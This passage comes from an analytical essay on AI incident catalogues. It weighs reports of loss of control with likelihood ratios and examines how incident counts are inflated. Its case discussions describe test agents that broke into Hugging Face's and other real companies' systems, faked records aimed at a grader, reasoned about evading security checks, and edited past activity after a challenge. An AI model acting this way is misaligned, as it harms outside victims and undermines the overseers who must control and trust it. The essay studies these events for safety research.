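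OpenAI has continued to revise its account. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records that the company added the limited use of four accounts on outside services, and stated that the AISI and Irregular incidents were separate and that Astra was not involved. However, OpenAI's technical report describes another model in Astra's family that regained control of the package store on 19 July, using material left by earlier agents, and then entered OpenAI's own systems. That activity had a different victim and did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack, so it should have its own entry. Dubach recommends dated corrections that preserve what an organisation knew at each stage, which is good practice for catalogues too.

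The verb in a news report can determine who seems to have acted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, although Anthropic describes an open path and no deliberate attempt to escape. Someone coding the incident from that article would overstate the agents' role. Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which attributes the attack to the institute, so someone coding from that wording would leave out the agents' role.

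The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, although Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the view that they were. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything, and AISI has no product to promote. But developers do benefit from a reputation for powerful models, and that is a reason to prefer METR's account over a company's where both cover the same point.

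### Two readings of the logs

One reading of these events is that the agents followed people's instructions to attack and went past a boundary that was broken or missing. Another is that they exceeded limits they could recognise. OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", whereas Anthropic stresses the misconfiguration in its own case. Anthropic's account needs closer checking because it is easier for a developer to give about its own models.

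A single run can fit first one reading and then the other. An entry should record a *recognition point*, the first place in the log where the agent identifies the target in its reasoning as real or off limits, and what the agent did next. Before that point, an agent with orders to hack and a false description of its surroundings may be acting much as its operators intended, but that is harder to say of an agent that continues afterwards.

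Opus 4.7 continued past the recognition point in all four runs, while the research model stopped after crossing it. The second reading has strong support for the Hugging Face agents, since their instructions had restricted them to one vulnerability and many of them noted that the attack went beyond their task. They also received assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions, which would be a partial defence. This is plausible because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, but it does not explain why agents continued after writing that the user had not authorised the target.

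Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. In Anthropic's test, it correctly identified the danger, then reasoned its way back to a harmless interpretation, that it was in a simulation. This could be an honest mistake about an unfamiliar environment, or the model may have favored that conclusion because it allowed it to finish the task. To tell these apart, researchers could restart the run from just before that reasoning and vary what was at stake. If Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation equally often when the answer made no difference to the task, an honest mistake would be more likely. If it did so mainly when a real internet would have required it to stop, it would be more likely that wanting to finish the task had influenced its reasoning.

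It is also unclear from AISI's logs whether the agent thought it was dealing with a real person. Editing its past activity after a challenge suggests that it expected a real person to object, though it might have done the same with a simulated person if it thought it was playing an attacker in an exercise. AISI reports mixed evidence about what the agent believed, and the reasoning it wrote just before the edit is the place to look for an answer. It would also help to know how many of the 10 runs used correct prompts and how many used faulty ones. A similar rate of misconduct under both would weaken the excuse that the agents saw no legitimate solution.

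OpenAI has tried a comparison of this kind in preliminary experiments. The tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. This is a good reason not to use the July behaviour to predict behaviour in ordinary use. It doesn't support the first reading, though, because an agent that respects a limit when reminded, and writes that it is breaking the limit when not reminded, could recognise the limit both times.

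These findings depend on the logs being complete and accurate. Some records were faked, METR's data lacked a little under a tenth of the agents' activity on the board, and METR could not rule out subtler tampering. METR also relied heavily on AI software to examine the transcripts because they were too long for people to read. An entry should therefore record who examined the logs, how they did it, and what they found.

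METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded two of the questions that, according to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to answer: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. OpenAI investigated the training itself. It had also locked the research model away after the incident, so METR could not put the agents back in the same situation to see what they would do.

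### Where SB 53 leaves these events

The exclusion for evaluations in California's SB 53 is an awkward fit for tests that reach real systems. The analysis below applies the statute's wording to the published accounts and is not a ruling by any authority.

No account reports a death, an injury or damage anywhere near a billion dollars, so the triggers that depend on harm do not apply. The Hugging Face attack was too small in scale to count as a catastrophic risk under the law, but it resembles two things the law lists under that term: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

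The remaining clause covers models that deceive their own developer to get round its controls or monitoring, but it excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Anthropic's cases fall outside the clause regardless of that exclusion, because nothing suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic. If anything, the false statement was in the prompt. AISI's case is the clearest attempt to deceive people in the group, but it also falls outside the clause, because the agent's targets were a maintainer and other members of the public, none of whom had developed the model.

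The Hugging Face agents come closer. They faked records of their actions, and METR found that they often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's. Three points remain unclear:

1. *What counts as controls or monitoring.* The agents aimed the faked records at a grader. A grader measures a model's performance and may not be a control in the law's sense, while a security check more obviously is.
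2. *What "this behavior" refers to.* OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Since the phrase refers back to deception, the exclusion probably does not apply. A company could argue for a broader reading, on which a hacking test covers whatever a model does to break through barriers.
3. *Where an evaluation ends.* The agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they entered Hugging Face's servers. The law does not say whether conduct on a stranger's system remains within "the context of an evaluation".

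Even if all three points were decided against OpenAI, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' skill and coordination could support that finding, while the safeguards in customers' versions could count against it.

The evaluation exclusion doesn't mention training, so it would not obviously cover a model that deceived its developer during a training run like those in May. The same deception would be exempt in a test designed to provoke it. In the SB 53 field, the Hugging Face entry should read "unclear, deception clause", and the other four should read "no".

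## Weighing a single entry as evidence about loss of control

Two people could agree that every field in the entry for the Hugging Face break-in is correct and still disagree about how much it should change anyone's mind about loss of control. Someone who expected such an attack may think it proves them right, while a sceptic may attribute it to a badly sealed test.

Courts have a similar problem when they weigh blood stains and DNA matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how to use probability theory to compare how much more probable the evidence would be under one claim than under a rival claim. This approach remains a minority view among legal scholars, partly because it is hard to put a number on a person's guilt. That difficulty matters less for a catalogue, where rough ranges are usually enough.

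### Stating the claim

A criminal case can involve claims at three levels: that the blood on a jacket is the victim's, that Smith stabbed the victim, and that Smith is guilty of manslaughter. A DNA match is direct evidence only for the claim about the blood. Establishing guilt takes further evidence, however good the match is.

Claims about an AI failure have similar levels:

- *Trace*: the agent ran this command in this session.
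- *Conduct*: the agent overrode a limit that it had recognised.
- *Conclusion*: people cannot keep systems like this one under control.

For the Replit deletion, the trace is well supported, the conduct is disputed, and the conclusion about loss of control is far from established. People who cite lists of failures usually have evidence of traces but want readers to accept that conclusion.

A usable claim also names a system, a setting and a rate. "AI systems deceive people" is too vague to weigh, but "This coding agent, with its normal safeguards, hides a destructive action from its user in about 1 session in 200" is specific enough. The competing claim should be equally specific, and it helps to settle both before looking at the evidence. Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* describes quantitatively how he expected to change his mind. Doing this in advance makes it harder to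 decide afterwards that one had predicted whatever happened.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The *prior odds* are how probable the claim is, compared with its rival, before one considers the entry. The *posterior odds* are the same comparison afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is

P(entry | claim) / P(entry | rival).

The entry supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, supports the rival if it is below 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 10, the posterior odds are 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%, so the claim is still probably false even though the entry was strong evidence for it.

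People often consider how likely the evidence is under one explanation but not under the other. In an example from *Legal Probabilism*, a prosecutor in a child abuse case shows that a child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do this. If 3% of abused children also do it, the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, even if confused agents seldom make up data, the invented data in the Replit case suggests a cover-up only if agents that are hiding something make up data more often.

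Another mistake, the *prosecutor's fallacy*, is to confuse the probability of a log given an innocent error with the probability of an innocent error given the log. Suppose an innocent error would produce a certain log in 1 run in 2,000, and a misaligned agent would produce it in 1 run in 200. The log is then 10 times as likely under misalignment, but if the prior odds of misalignment are 1 to 99, the innocent explanation is still about 91% likely. The fallacy would put it at 1 in 2,000.

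The ratio also compares only two explanations at a time, and there may be others. A log could strongly favour "the agent planned the attack on the matplotlib maintainer" over "the agent misread the situation", but not over "the operator told it to". A cataloguer should therefore compare the explanation with each alternative that is still plausible and report the lowest ratio.

### One case in how many runs

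The figures in this example are invented. The worrying claim is that an agent conceals damage from its user in 1 run in 200. The rival is that it never does so deliberately, but that ordinary errors produce something indistinguishable in 1 run in 2,000. A researcher searches *n* independent runs and reports that at least one case turned up. The likelihood ratio of that report is

[1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ].

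| Runs searched | Chance of at least one case if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio for "at least one case" | Ratio for "exactly one case" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 63.3% | 9.5% | 6.65 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 1.58 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.01 | Almost 0 |

A report from a search of 200 runs is fairly good evidence for the claim, but one from a search of 10,000 is almost no evidence, because the researcher would nearly always have found a case whether or not the claim was true. The transcript may be equally alarming in both searches, so a reader who sees only the transcript cannot tell which search it came from. Each entry therefore has to record how many runs were searched.

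The number of cases is still informative. 10,000 runs should produce about 50 cases if the claim is true and about 5 if it is false. With 19 cases the evidence favours the rival by a factor of nearly 4, and with 20 it favours the claim by a factor of nearly 3. Reporting only that at least one case was found leaves this information out, as does publishing the most striking transcript without the count, since a large search will almost always produce something striking.

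The last column also implies that finding exactly one case in more than about 510 runs counts against the claim, because if the claim were true there should have been more. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the same effect for a test of 520 harmful prompts. A single harmful answer multiplies the odds that a model's rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000, rather than half that, by 1.54. But it cuts the odds that the rate is 1 in 100, rather than half that, to about a seventh of what they were, because a model with a rate of 1 in 100 would be expected to give about five harmful answers.

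The ratio depends on the lookalike rate, which people usually know least about. If errors produced lookalikes in 1 run in 500, the ratio after 200 runs would fall from 6.65 to 1.9, and at 1 in 10,000 it would rise to 32. Control conditions measure how often lookalikes occur, which is a good reason to spend effort on them. Summerfield and colleagues found that much of the research on scheming lacked them.

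It isn't always clear what counts as a run. In Kaur's view, a skilled tester who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last reply, has carried out a single trial. For real incidents, the number of runs is often missing. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which reviews that year's test incidents, finds exposure figures only in AISI's report. That is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which said it had searched 141,006 runs, though the number of those runs in which the machine was online would be more useful.

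One might object that a wider search should make a discovery more convincing. Lawyers have had this argument about DNA databases. A search of 338,000 profiles identified John Puckett as the only match for traces from a 1972 crime. About 1 man in 1.1 million should have his profile. A defence expert multiplied that frequency by the size of the database and calculated a chance of roughly one in three that somebody in it would match, which made the evidence seem weak. Critics of this method replied that the court had to decide whether Puckett himself left the traces, and that the search had strengthened the case against him by ruling out everyone else in the database.

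Both arguments can apply to a catalogue of AI failures. If the claim is about one session, such as whether Replit's agent knew that it was deleting live data, the number of other sessions doesn't weaken the evidence from a revealing line in the log. But if the claim is that an agent tends to misbehave, every session tests that claim, and the sessions without misbehaviour count against it. The defence expert's reasoning, though doubtful in Puckett's case, suits a list of AI failures rather well.

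### Claims of existence and claims of rate

One sound case refutes the claim that AI systems never behave in a certain way, but it is very little evidence of how often they do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe their best examples from X as "real-world proofs of existence", meaning that at least some models behave this way in some circumstances. A single entry can support this limited claim if it is authentic and the obvious alternative explanations have been ruled out.

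A reproduced failure can be very strong evidence of capability. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would report the failure in a model that cannot produce it. If ε is 5%, the ratio is 20. A test that finds no failure has a ratio close to 1, because a model that can produce a rare failure will usually not do so during the test. These ratios shouldn't be compared with those in the table above, because they concern whether a model can produce the failure rather than how often it does.

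A single case may not even establish what kind of behaviour it was. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player calling an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and it takes more calls to find out which. They also quote a study of deception whose researchers called their single example an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice. They point out that such caveats do not stop other people from citing the result as stronger evidence.

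Evidence that a failure can happen still matters, because a system with enough users will produce rare failures regularly. At ten million sessions a day, a failure that occurs in one in a million sessions will happen about ten times a day. If the damage is irreversible, even one occurrence may be too many. But estimating how often a failure will happen requires the number of sessions and a rough idea of the failure rate, and evidence that it can happen doesn't provide either.

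Evidence can also make scheming seem less likely. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can reason at length and know a great deal about how AI training works. Its author would once have thought such models had a real chance of scheming during training, but became less worried because the models' written reasoning in regular training environments showed no sign of it, even in a version that nobody had trained to make its reasoning look harmless.

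How reassuring it is to find no traces of scheming depends on how likely a scheming model would be to leave them. Their absence is some evidence against scheming in a model that reasons openly, but the likelihood ratio moves back towards 1 for a model that can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, as OpenAI suspects GPT-6 Astra can. Catalogues of failures don't record what people looked for and did not find, so a reader who relies on them will see only evidence that raises the odds of scheming.

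### What each kind of entry bears on

The table rates the categories from earlier sections against the four parts of a claim about loss of control, with a separate row for tests that reached real systems. Each rating is for a well-documented entry.

| Kind of entry | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled evaluation | Strong: repeated success is unlikely to be luck | Moderate: it shows a tendency in the test, which may not carry over | Weak: the experimenters usually supply the means | Weak: there is seldom any damage to undo |
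| Security vulnerability | Weak: obeying a hidden command takes little skill | Weak: the harmful aim comes from an outsider | Strong: it shows a way past real safeguards, until somebody closes it | Some: it shows how fast people fix a flaw that a friendly finder reports |
| Deliberate misuse | Strong: the system did the work, though people may have helped | Weak: the users chose the aim, and the case shows only that refusals can fail | Moderate: real defences gave way, but people planned the route | Some: it shows how people caught a human-led operation, which might stop when its leaders do |
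| Failure in ordinary use | Weak: most of the damaging actions were simple | Moderate to strong: nobody asked for the harm, but error may explain it | Strong: the permissions were real | Strong: it shows whether stop commands and backups worked |
| Test that reached real systems | Strong: agents got into systems that nobody had built for the test | Moderate to strong: agents chose the targets, but under unusual pressure | Moderate: outside defences failed, but the usual safeguards were often off | Strong: real people had to notice the activity and stop it |

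"Strong" in this table means that an entry's ratio on that part can be far from 1 in either direction. For example, Replit's recovery of the deleted database is strong, reassuring evidence about recovery.

The bottom row is the hardest to rate, mainly because of the pressure on the agents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents, only one of them in deployment. In six, the available documents describe tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted scope. In nine more, it is unclear from the reports whether the agent could have done so. An agent that breaks out only when it has no legitimate way to finish has a narrower fault than one that breaks out whenever this is convenient, and for most of these incidents the reports don't show which fault the agent had.

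The propensity rating can also change after publication. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure, partly because its models had stated that they were in a simulation. According to *Deviant Machines*, Anthropic concluded in September that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. This counts against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake and gives the entry more weight as evidence about propensity, although what the models did and who was affected stayed the same.

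### Why a fixed weight for each category misleads

Entries within a category differ too much to be scored by category, for example with three points for a failure in real use and one for a test.

Here are two invented entries about whether an agent hides its mistakes from users. The first is a cropped screenshot from X. If the agent does hide mistakes, there is a 90% chance that somebody would have posted such a screenshot. If it doesn't, there is still a 60% chance, because of jokes, fakes and missing context. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The second entry is a test with clear instructions, an honest way to finish and a control condition. Its result had a 60% chance of appearing if the agent hides mistakes and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so the ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12.

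Behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. If this doubt raises the 5% to 20%, the test's ratio falls to 3, which is still twice the screenshot's. A scoring system that gave three points for real use and one for a test would rank the two entries in the wrong order.

Among the real entries, OpenAI's controlled evaluation, which reran 54,218 coding tasks, is better evidence about what a coding agent does unprompted than the screenshot that may show Claude trying to deceive its summariser.

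Grading each study on its merits avoids part of the problem. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and had a result likely to hold outside the experiment. No study got the top mark on the last criterion. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties, including deception and reward hacking, and "weakly implausible" for situational awareness. They called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it had conflicting results.

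These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely", although many readers will take it that way. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also lose information. A study that fails on any one point counts as speculative, so a positive finding from an artificial test can get the same label as no finding. The systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the verdict on situational awareness may be the most outdated, because the output of newer models often includes remarks that they are being tested.

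### Entries that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is a quick way to combine entries, but it works only if the entries are independent of each other, both if the claim is true and if it is false. A mistaken assumption of independence helped to convict Sally Clark, a British mother whose two baby sons had died. A paediatrician told the court that the chance of one cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But a genetic or environmental cause of the first death could also have made the second more likely. An appeal court later reversed the conviction.

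Suppose three teams each report that an AI model hides its mistakes. If the claim is true, all three reports were certain to appear. If it is false, each still had a 10% chance of appearing because of a flaw in the test scenario. A single report is therefore 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 10.

- If each team built its own scenario, the three together have a ratio of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.
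- If all three used the same scenario, one flaw explains all the reports, and the ratio stays at 10.
- If half of each team's 10% comes from a part of the scenario that they share, and the rest from their own separate work, the chance of three false reports is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501. The ratio is about 20.

The last result matters most because even partial overlap reduces 1,000 to 20. The second and third reports make it unlikely that the first was a fluke of one team's work, but they can't rule out a flaw all three share.

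Entries in a catalogue are often related. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, tasks with no permitted solution recur across the 2026 incidents, and most of METR's list came from a single company's reports. Entries can also share a scorer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored every post behind the observatory's 698 incidents, so if it tends to misclassify a certain kind of error as concealment, it will have done so throughout.

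Within a single test, statisticians correct for overlap with the *design effect*. If prompts come in groups of *m* similar ones and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, then

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 25 prompts to a group and a modest within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur observes that developers almost never publish the figures needed for this calculation. For example, Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2 gave a harmful result for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

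Nobody will have a measured ρ for a mixed catalogue. Recording the model, test design, reporter and scorer for every entry is a workable substitute. A reader can then count all the entries that share one of these as a single entry and check whether the argument still holds.

### What to believe and what to do

If an entry has a ratio of 2 and the claim it supports is still improbable, it may be sensible to act on the claim anyway, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect.

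Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence about loss of control calls for better tests and monitoring, and justifies neither dismissal nor alarm. Their reasons are that the outcome could be irreversible and that the gaps in the evidence can often be closed. They add that some evidence may never become strong, because realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities would be irresponsible. Regulators who demand the same standard of proof for every risk would then systematically neglect loss of control.

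Summerfield and colleagues object to the related argument that, because the stakes are so high, researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming. They argue that letting the importance of an outcome affect how researchers read the data leads to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that isn't credible damages the whole field.

Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. The stakes should affect the decision but not the likelihood ratio. Under the rule Kaur uses, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, where L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. A worse potential outcome raises L, which lowers the odds at which the developer should delay release but doesn't change the odds that the model is unsafe.

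In the invented example, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and finding at least one case in 200 runs raises them to about 1 to 15. A precaution that would prevent the harm is then worth taking if the harm is more than 15 times as bad as the burden of the precaution. The threshold would be 99 times without the entry, and it is 98 times if the case came from a search of 10,000 runs. Somebody may still have good reasons for the precaution after such a search, but they come from the prior odds and the stakes. The entry barely changes the odds, so citing it as the justification would be misleading.

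The danger is that a large enough L can justify anything. Uuk and colleagues recognise this and use plausibility to screen out risks that are merely imaginable, since a society that guarded against all of them would exhaust its resources. But their labels are too coarse to use in a rule of this kind. Evidence that is "weakly plausible" might give odds of 1 to 15 or 1 to 15,000, which would support very different measures.

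In practice, the decision often depends on how burdensome the measure is. Logs, backups and narrow permissions are easy to adopt and also protect against ordinary errors, so a weak entry can be enough to justify them. Tests of how well a model persuades people or copies itself are also useful for preventing misuse. Withdrawing a widely used product requires much stronger evidence. Gathering more evidence is usually a good first step, but Uuk and colleagues point out that in the worst cases people might not detect the incident, or might not recover from it, so monitoring alone is not enough.

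Taking a precaution can require less evidence than deciding what an AI system was trying to do. On 27 June, OpenAI decided to let its hacking test continue. Pausing one test would have had very little downside, so it was worth doing even before anyone had settled the question of the agents' aims.

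## Reading totals and trends from a catalogue

Few readers weigh entries one at a time. They more often see a total, or a headline reporting that the total has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI systems, how often the systems do harm per use, and how likely it is that somebody notices and reports the harm. As a formula,

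entries = uses × failures per use × share of failures that reach the catalogue.

A catalogue can grow faster even when an agent is just as reliable as before. Suppose people run an agent 10 million times a month, it fails in 1 session in 100,000, and 10% of the failures reach a catalogue. That makes 100 failures and 10 new entries a month. A year later, people run it 30 million times a month, and 16% of the failures reach the catalogue because more users post them online. At the same failure rate, there are now 300 failures and 48 new entries a month, so the catalogue is growing 4.8 times as fast. The observatory's rise from 65 to 319 incidents was about as large. More use and reporting could explain that rise, but the count alone can't show whether they did.

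To find out whether the agent has become worse, one has to divide the growth in entries by the growth in use and by the growth in reporting. Companies sometimes publish usage figures, but hardly anybody measures reporting, which strongly affects the answer. The table uses the same 4.8-fold rise in entries and threefold rise in use.

| Assumed change in reporting | Implied change in failures per use |
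|---|---|
| None | 60% more |
| 1.6 times as likely | None |
| 2.4 times as likely | A third fewer |

A failure rate also depends on whether use is counted in sessions or actions. If an agent makes a destructive mistake in 1 action out of 10,000, a session of 10 actions goes wrong about once in 1,000 times and a session of 100 actions about once in 100. If people give the agent longer jobs, it will therefore fail in a larger share of sessions even if it is just as reliable per action. The two rates can move in different directions, so cataloguers should state which one they are using.

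### Where events drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel that leads to an entry in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, make a record that survives, and disclose it to someone who will report it. The database then has to capture the report, and the event has to fall within its scope. Because the losses multiply, an event with an 80% chance of getting through each stage has only a 26% chance of becoming an entry, and at 50% per stage the chance is below 2%.

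Catalogues over-represent failures that are easy to detect. People will usually notice a deleted database, but they may never discover a mistake that an agent has hidden. A catalogue is therefore likely to miss the cases that matter most to an argument about scheming.

A catalogue misses harm when *attribution* fails because the harm appears to have another cause. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal. No claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company might blame an employee or an ordinary bug.

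At the *disclosure* stage, a catalogue loses incidents that organisations prefer to keep private. A firm that cleans up after its own agent has little reason to tell anyone, and governments may keep terrorism-related incidents quiet for national security reasons. Researchers, however, usually want to publish their tests. Controlled evaluations are therefore more likely to be disclosed than failures inside companies, which can make tests look like a larger part of the problem than they are.

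*Capture* depends on how a catalogue collects incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AIID (84%). Most of them send in articles they happen to come across, so the total partly measures how much a small group of volunteers reads. Capture also varies between catalogues. Of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of children, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. The study removed duplicates, so the split may also depend on which catalogue it credited for incidents that appeared in more than one.

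*Scope* rules exclude some events that reach the editors, including most tests and most failures that a built-in safeguard stopped. If the editors change a rule, the total can suddenly rise or fall.

One event can also enter a catalogue several times. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears weeks later, when somebody sues, may start a second entry. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID listed 1,460 incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, later combined the monitor with the AIID and AIAAIC, checked the monitor's records for actual harm and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the monitor. The monitor's count was a third lower than it had been some months earlier, partly because events also recorded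 in the other two databases no longer counted towards its total.

### A narrower question

As a remedy, Mengesha and colleagues propose that the analyst write a *monitoring question* before counting anything. The question has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to be counted) and the timeframe. They call the scheme SORT, after the initials.

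For a catalogue concerned with control, such a question might be: of the sessions where a coding agent can change a live database but the user has told it not to, in how many each quarter does the agent destroy data? The Replit deletion counts, but EchoLeak, the spying campaign and the blackmail test don't, regardless of whether they are classed as "incidents".

The analyst then estimates two quantities for each of two periods, the total harm and the *exposure*, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Each estimate gets one of four evidence tiers:

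1. an authoritative source measures the quantity directly;
2. the analyst combines several partial sources;
3. experts give a plausible range;
4. the analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Comparing the growth of estimated harm with the growth of estimated exposure shows whether harm per exposure has gone up or down, which leads to one of four labels. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker estimate.

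| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence isn't enough to separate the trends from noise, the label is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding, because a regulator can learn from it which data are missing. A company that runs coding agents could probably answer the question about live databases from its own logs, but outsiders would have to abstain.

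One of their own attempts ended that way, when they asked how many large financial organisations suffer data breaches after attacks that use AI. In the telecoms company Verizon's widely used annual survey, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contribute data. No source recorded which of the breaches involved AI. They conclude that the method is generally a poor fit for intentional harm, because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Cataloguers can therefore hope for better denominators for failures in ordinary use than for deliberate misuse.

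The method's main advantage is that a steady bias cancels out. If a database always records 5% of cases, the 5% drops out when one period's count is divided by the other's. But the share of AI failures that gets reported probably hasn't stayed steady, given how much more attention they now get.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers American users who seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its monitoring question is how many conversations per year there are in which the chatbot responds badly.

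The search software found two AIID matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025, with a total assessed harm of 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of this apparent increase of at least 5,000-fold comes from two composite entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

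Three of the twelve were safety tests. They were included because the software did not assess the opportunity, the part of the question that would have excluded a tester with no need of support. More testing that year would have raised the total even if no user had been harmed.

The OECD monitor's raw match counts were less reliable. They rose nearly tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories by hand, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

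So Mengesha and colleagues turned to other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, whose number they estimated from web traffic and published user counts. OpenAI had also published how often its successive models gave undesired responses in such conversations. From these rates, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

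| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| With a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The classification is *Mitigating*, with medium confidence. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 58.6% of the outcomes were Mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

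The label could mislead, because the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. The result also relies on OpenAI's data more than the many sources suggest. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the assumed share of bad responses, so harm per conversation could fall only if that share fell. The user counts, surveys and traffic data affect the size of the totals, but the direction of the result comes from OpenAI's figures about its own models, extended to all of its competitors. Those figures also concern "challenging" conversations, in which models probably do worse than usual. The 60% may therefore be too high for ordinary conversations, though the trend could still be right.

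The simulation's percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because it drew harm and exposure independently even though harm had been calculated from exposure. The search tool's rules require it to abstain when either year has fewer than three full matches. The AIID data have two matches in 2024, so they can't support a trend by that standard, yet the case study cites them as pointing in the same direction as the main estimate.

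Even so, this answer is much better than either database total because its question and assumptions are explicit, so a critic can replace the doubtful figure with a better one. The incident databases supplied examples and a minimum, but the minimum was too low to matter much, since even its upper end, 110,025, is less than 3% of the 4 million.

### A total that became an entry

The OECD monitor's entry of 29 August 2026 treats a news story about the observatory's July total as one event and classifies it as an incident. The entry's AI-generated explanation bases this classification on "multiple realized harms", including "injury to persons via cyberattacks". According to the explanation, the label "Complementary Information", which the monitor keeps for background material, does not apply.

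That label would have been the better choice. The story was about a count of posts on X, and in the observatory's published study most of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score and did limited harm. After a newspaper reported the count and a classifier processed the story, the catalogue listed these cases, some of them doubtful, as a single event with injured people.

This inflates a count of the monitor's entries by one, but it could add 300 to a total that sums the harm within each entry, as Mengesha and colleagues do. Software that compares titles and dates would probably miss the overlap with the observatory's own data, because the story's title and date differ from those of every post.

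News coverage of a rising total can also lead to new entries, which raise the next total. A catalogue can prevent this by using a field to mark sources that are themselves compilations and counting those sources as zero events.

### What aviation and medicine do with reports

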